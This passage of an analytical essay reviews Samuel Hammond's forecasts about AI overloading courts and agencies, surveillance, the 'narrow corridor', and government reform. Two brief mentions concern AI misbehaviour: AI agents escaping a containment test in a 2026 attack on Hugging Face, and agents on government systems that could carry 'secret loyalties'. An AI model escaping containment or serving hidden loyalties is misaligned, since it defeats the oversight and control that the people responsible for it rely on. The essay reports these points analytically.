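Courts provide the clearest evidence of AI-related overload. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year the share reached 16.8%, or 41,490 cases, up from an earlier average of 23,210. The increase came from plaintiffs, mostly in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where drafting documents is a large part of the work. Patent and securities cases barely changed.

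These cases also generate more work. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of filings, orders and other docket entries per court in the first 180 days of self-represented cases was 158% above the pre-AI average. Yet the share of these cases that finished within 180 days was about the same as before the pandemic, so courts haven't slowed down in the way Hammond's comparison with a denial-of-service attack would suggest.

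Everyone got access to the AI tools at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found a similar increase and estimated that 13.9% of the recent complaints it tested, which excluded those on standard forms, showed signs of AI drafting. The increase makes up about a third of the current self-represented share, so AI-drafted complaints would account for less than half of the increase even if none of them would have existed without AI. Some people may have asked a chatbot for advice and then written the complaint themselves, or something else may be contributing. The complaints that showed signs of AI were more likely to be dismissed, so at least some of the extra work for judges isn't helping the people who file.

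Evidence on public comments is thinner. In June 2025, Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The agency normally gets a handful of comments on an item. When staff contacted a small sample of the senders, only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages. It isn't clear how the campaign used AI, so Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* is more cautious in its text than in its headline. CiviClick denies using AI to fabricate messages or sending any without consent. The board had other reasons to hesitate, including a federal prosecutor's threat to challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court.

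The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that an AI detector rated 131 of 144 comments in two Federal Communications Commission proceedings as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. The comments came mainly from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, so they provide little evidence about mass comment campaigns.

More comments aren't necessarily an attack. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models made it significantly easier for people to write comments. Some of those people may have had something useful to say that they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

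Agencies can probably handle a flood of comments better than courts can handle a flood of lawsuits. An agency can use software to group thousands of similar comments and answer them together. The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is meant to help agencies manage mass and computer-generated comments. A federal court has to deal with each lawsuit separately, and only Congress can create more judgeships. If overload pushes public functions into private hands, civil disputes are a likely first case, and Hammond expects many of them to move to private arbitration.

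### The forecast so far

Part III puts dates on its predictions. The first group covers 2024 to 2027, so the ones that haven't come true still have a year left.

Hammond expected the vast majority of online content to be synthetic within a few years. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new English-language web articles, and that the share had levelled off. That falls short of a vast majority, though articles are only one kind of content.

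Hammond was largely right that news organisations and Hollywood would be among the first to fight AI. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025. But the prediction was fairly safe, because Hollywood's writers were already on strike, partly over AI, when he made it. Some publishers, including News Corp, have chosen to sell licences to AI companies instead.

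Hammond also predicted that office automation would feel like the downsizing wave of the late 1990s. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, so these layoffs are not yet a wave, although the count leaves out jobs that companies decided not to fill.

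Hammond expected AI agents to leak onto the internet and infect computers, like the Morris worm of 1988. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was similar in one respect, because the agents escaped a test that was supposed to contain them. But they went after a particular target, whereas a worm copies itself from one machine to the next.

The prediction of a global rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications looks wrong so far. Governments have restricted chip exports and paid for some public computing centres, but private companies still own most of the largest centres. The related prediction that open platforms would restrict access to keep out bots has been more accurate. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in 2025.

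Most of the scenario is still in the future. AI lobbyists flood congressional offices with emails in 2028–2031, and tax audits collapse in 2032–2035. Families leave public schools in large numbers in 2036–2039, and cities turn themselves into company towns after 2040. The scenario also puts a surge in AI-assisted lawsuits in 2032–2035, but self-represented filings had already nearly doubled by 2025.

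## Surveillance state, fragmentation or reform

Hammond thinks liberal democracy could give way to either private government or a state that uses AI to watch everyone. He traces both dangers to the spread of cheap, powerful tools, which the x-ray glasses in Part I represent.

### The x-ray glasses

The glasses look ordinary and also work on old photographs. Hammond describes three possible responses, which are new norms, physical protection and state enforcement. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, he added that a government might confiscate everyone else's glasses and keep its own. He expects some mixture of the three.

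Hammond rules out voluntary restraint because the glasses create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by making a choice that leaves them all worse off if everyone makes it. Suppose owning a pair makes a person 2 better off, and living among other owners makes them 5 worse off. If nobody has the glasses, everyone gets 0, and if everybody has them, everyone gets −3. But each person is 2 better off buying a pair whether the others abstain (2 instead of 0) or buy (−3 instead of −5), so everyone buys.

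This depends on the glasses being hard to spot. A phone can also take pictures in a changing room, but other people will notice someone holding one up, so shame and the threat of punishment are mostly enough to deter it.

Face search followed Hammond's pattern quite closely. Google said in 2011 that it had built a tool for identifying people from photographs but had decided not to release it. A small company, Clearview AI, later collected billions of photographs from the web and built one anyway. In a 2022 legal settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to most private buyers in the United States, but many police forces could go on using it.

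### Why wider access could mean more surveillance

Hammond borrows Nassim Taleb's "minority rule", the idea that a few people can set the rules for everyone. Fewer than 2% of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts. The nineteen hijackers of September 11 changed how everyone boards a plane. Hammond thinks the United States overreacted to the attacks, because fear of flying may have caused about 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year and the security measures outlasted the fear.

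Suppose one person in a million would use a certain AI system to poison a city's water. If 1,000 vetted researchers have the system, the chance that any of them would do so is about one in 1,000. If 300 million people have it, about 300 of them would, and nobody knows which ones. The police could watch the 1,000 researchers, but with 300 million users they have a reason to watch everybody.

Hammond directs this paradox at supporters of open models, which anyone can download and run. Many of them want to stop governments from monopolising AI. He shares that goal and calls open models an essential check on monopoly. But he argues that if dangerous abilities spread faster than defences, open release could bring about the surveillance state its supporters fear. This depends on defences falling behind, since a water company that can fix flaws in its software before attackers find them doesn't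 need the police to watch its customers.

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib start from a similar possibility but reach a more hopeful conclusion. If ordinary people could get devastating weapons, leaders would have more to fear from a revolt, and so more reason to share wealth through institutions that are hard to undo, such as elections. That might satisfy a movement with demands, but it would do little about the lone attackers the minority rule describes, who want nothing a government can offer.

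### Laws that assume imperfect enforcement

Surveillance can also grow without any new law. Hammond argues that legislators wrote existing laws expecting the police to miss most offences, so better detection makes the same laws much harsher.

Bullock and colleagues use the law on stop signs as their example. Drivers often roll through empty junctions, and the police rarely intervene. Tesla's driver-assistance software did the same until a 2022 recall, when the company removed the behaviour from almost 54,000 cars. They attribute the behaviour to training on human driving, but Tesla had deliberately programmed it as an option. Human drivers decide afresh at each sign, but Tesla had to write its decision down as a rule, which a regulator could read without having to watch a junction.

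If the fine is $200 and the police catch one rolling stop in 500, each rolling stop costs the driver 40 cents on average. A camera at every junction would raise that to $200 without any change in the law. To keep the old level of punishment, the legislature would have to cut the fine to 40 cents or permit rolling stops at empty junctions. Bullock and colleagues hope that automation will force such reforms. In his reply to Hammond's theses, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agrees about enforcement and thinks all laws will need adjusting, even those unrelated to AI.

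Cheap detection doesn't have to lead to perfect enforcement, though. Speed cameras have been able to catch every passing driver for decades, and British police guidance still generally allows 10% plus 2 mph over the limit before a driver faces any penalty. Officials can program leniency into a machine, but someone has to choose the margin and defend it, which an officer who ignores an offence never had to do.

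### The narrow corridor

Hammond's standard for a good outcome comes from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to keep order and a society strong enough to restrain it. They call a state that overpowers society a despotic Leviathan, and use the term absent Leviathan where the state is too weak to protect people.

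In Part II, Hammond compares Switzerland with Afghanistan, two mountainous countries with strong local loyalties. Switzerland's 26 cantons run many of their own affairs within a shared legal order, while Afghanistan's weak state allowed the Taliban to impose order by force. He concludes that weakening the state is not the same as promoting liberty.

AI could strengthen both sides. Bullock and colleagues describe agencies that analyse every camera feed in real time. They also describe individuals who use AI to build false identities and impenetrable financial structures, and billions of AI agents too active for any agency to follow. The corridor is a poor guide to which side will win, because the theory fits both a country that becomes a police state and one that falls apart.

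Society's strength has also depended on work. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory employment helped democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. A strike is much less effective if machines can do the job. In his theses, Hammond expects human labour to stay in demand because AI will make people more productive. Mowshowitz thinks this is too optimistic, since AI could take both a worker's job and the job they would have moved to. If he is right, society could become weaker relative to the state even if the state did nothing.

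Other researchers have warned that a government funded by taxes on AI could ignore its citizens, as some oil states do. Goldstein and Salib reply that those states own the oil and need few people to extract it. In a liberal society, they argue, private owners would hold most AI, so the government would still depend on them for revenue, and if there were only a few owners, the majority could vote to tax them. The reply is persuasive as long as elections still decide who gets taxed, but a despotic Leviathan would threaten voters' control over taxation.

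### What printing did to England

Hammond's main historical evidence that technology can push a country out of the corridor is the English Civil War, but the timing fits his argument poorly. He dates the near-collapse of press controls to 1643, but the war began in August 1642. Parliament had abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court that policed the press, in 1641, and in 1643 it tried to restore licensing. The flood of pamphlets was therefore partly a result of the political breakdown, though it surely made the conflict worse.

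The historian Conrad Russell gave three long-term causes of the English Civil War: the difficulty of ruling several kingdoms, religious division, and a system of royal finance that could not keep up with inflation and the cost of war. Charles I had to recall Parliament in 1640 because he needed money after a revolt in Scotland, and printing had little to do with his finances.

The printing press had more to do with the spread of Protestantism than with the English Civil War. The economist Jared Rubin found in 2014 that European cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Thriving cities attracted printers, so he used each city's distance from Mainz, where European printing began, to separate the effect of the press from that of prosperity. His result supports Hammond's claim that cheaper communication can change people's allegiances.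 It doesn't show that printing brings down governments, and England had had printing for more than 160 years before the war.

### How much is a package deal?

Hammond often describes technological change as a package deal. Industrialisation brought growth but also pollution and unemployment, and governments built bureaucracies and welfare states to deal with them. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, he said some kind of surveillance state was probably inevitable and the open question was how to limit and govern it.

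His interviewer, Daniel Barcay, objected that this way of talking hides human choice. He said societies can handle a transition much better or much worse, and people who believe it comes with a set outcome may stop trying. Hammond replied that history is like surfing, in that some surfers are better than others but nobody can do anything without a wave.

In his reply, Hammond concedes much of Barcay's point, since Barcay was asking for society to handle the change better. Hammond's own examples also support Barcay, because they show the same technology leading to at least three different outcomes. The internet helped protesters bring down governments in the Arab Spring. China studied those revolts and tightened its controls, while Western countries saw neither outcome.

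Goldstein and Salib argue that liberal institutions are sturdier than forecasts of crisis imply. They are answering philosophers who worry about the far future, not Hammond in particular, but their argument applies to him. They write that Marx correctly saw that industry could hold down wages and concentrate wealth, but did not foresee that markets and voters would respond. They also expect lower transaction costs to make markets work better, because AI can check quality, detect fraud and help people make credible promises.

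Goldstein and Salib have in mind the countries where liberalism survived. Germany was also an industrial democracy in 1933, and it did not resolve its crisis through elections. Goldstein and Salib also accept that liberal institutions may need radical updating, so their disagreement with Hammond is largely about speed. Britain took well over a century to get from the first factories to old-age pensions, and Hammond expects a much shorter transition this time.

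### AI inside the bureaucracy

Bullock and colleagues look at government on three levels, one of which is individual decisions. There they discuss the US tax agency, which audits many low-income families partly because their returns are simple enough for rule-based software to check. More capable AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich, but it would be harder to say who was responsible for a mistake, since nobody can punish an AI system as they can punish an official.

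AI could also change the structure of agencies. The paper describes scenarios in which one vast AI system does all of an agency's work, or many separate AI agents fill the posts people now hold. Either could be faster and more consistent than today's offices. But discretion would pass from thousands of officials to whoever controls the system, and the paper treats decision-making by very few people as incompatible with a free society.

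Their last level is democratic feedback. A "digital twin", an AI model of one citizen's preferences, could answer consultations or even vote on that person's behalf. They ask whether the twin would be accurate, whether someone could manipulate it, and whether people would lose something by no longer taking part themselves.

To stay in the corridor, they recommend privacy technology that lets an agency check one fact without seeing the rest of a person's file. They also want human oversight within agencies, new channels for public participation, small local experiments and research into how AI systems reach decisions. These proposals are sensible but general. The paper doesn't specify which decisions a person must always make, or what an agency should do when human reviewers can't keep up.

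Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise the paper by name, along with an essay in which Hammond promotes what he calls "DOGEmaxing". They object to the idea that bureaucracy is a chain of command that loses information on the way down, and that obedient AI agents could therefore perfect it. Much of an official's work is choosing between goals that nobody has ranked. The New Deal's Work Projects Administration had to stimulate the economy and give immediate help to the unemployed, and no formula could determine how much of one to give up for the other. Officials at every level settle such questions by adjusting to one another.

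Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI will simply strengthen autocrats. Chinese officials already manipulate the statistics their superiors use to judge them, and could manipulate the documents an AI system reads. Repression also stops people from showing dissent openly, so the state has less data for predicting it.

Some of their case rests on the weaknesses of current language models and may soon be out of date. The point about unranked goals should hold for longer, because even if a more capable system could predict the effects of each choice more accurately, someone would still have to decide whose interests come first. Bullock and colleagues partly accept this when they warn that AI may lack the judgement to weigh competing values, but that warning is hard to reconcile with their hope for dispassionate AI officials.

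### Hammond's remedies

Hammond wants stricter rules for the companies that build the most capable AI and looser rules for almost everyone else. In his theses, he supports safety tests and disclosure for training runs that cost more than $100 million. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, he paired this oversight with a "jubilee" on existing regulation in most sectors, because he thinks laws on health, finance and education will slow AI down more than AI laws will.

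Oversight of laboratories is also Hammond's best answer to the surveillance paradox. As Mowshowitz points out, a government that regulates how people use AI has to check on everyone, while one that regulates developers can inspect a few companies. This works only while few organisations can build dangerous systems and those organisations don't publish them. In Part I, Hammond therefore looks for a middle ground between licensing AI models like drugs and releasing every model as soon as training ends, but he gives no test for deciding which models to hold back.

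*Ninety-five theses on AI* calls for "firmware-level" reform of the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and the structure of agencies. In the interview, Hammond gives the example of the US health department, where he said staff could not share files because their offices used different systems. He would let officials try AI tools without asking permission and write the rules later, based on how officials had used the tools.

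Bullock and colleagues cite a study in India that shows why new software is not enough. A model identified fake firms, and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist, but the tax department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up.

Hammond hoped that DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in 2025, would overcome such obstacles. Walker (2025), in *Why DOGE Failed*, judged it against its promise to cut $2 trillion from the budget, later reduced to $1 trillion. DOGE's own final tally was a little over $200 billion, and outside reviewers found large errors in its figures. Hammond called the project "a huge mixed bag", but argued that useful modernisation was going on out of sight. He wanted a government able to reorganise itself, and savings are not the best measure of that.

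Hammond wanted to strengthen the state, but in the DOGEmaxing essay he also presents better public services as a first step that makes room for private ones (an "Uber for governance"). The same reforms could therefore lead towards the fragmentation he warns about elsewhere.

Estonia is a more encouraging model. Hammond discussed its "government-as-API" on Forethought's podcast. An API is a standard way for one program to request something from another. Since 2001, Estonian agencies have kept their own databases and answered one another's requests over a secure network called X-Road. The state generally may not ask people for information it already has. The system logs requests, and residents can look up many of the times an agency viewed their data, so they can monitor the state as well. An AI agent could use the same connections to file a tax return.

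But Estonia has fewer than 1.4 million people, and it built the system within a decade of independence, when it had few old computers to replace. A fault in a shared system can also affect many users at once. In 2017, a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 identity cards forced the government to suspend the cards' digital certificates until cardholders updated them.

Hammond's other model, the United Arab Emirates, is harder to defend. On the podcast, he presented it as a preview of government in a world of plenty and called it a force for a more secular and liberal Islam. A reader objected that it was probably supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a militia in Sudan's civil war that by some estimates is responsible for about 60,000 deaths in the city of El Fasher. The UAE denies backing the militia. The country also fails Hammond's own test at home, because it has a strong state and a society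 with little power to restrain it. Citizens make up only about a tenth of the population, and voters cannot replace the rulers.

In November 2026, Hammond wrote in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that frontier models were already superintelligent "by any commonsense definition" and needed their own policy field. He also warned that untested agents on government systems could have "secret loyalties" to someone else. Testing for such loyalties takes time, and he had warned in his theses that extra layers of process and oversight would raise the risk of government failure.
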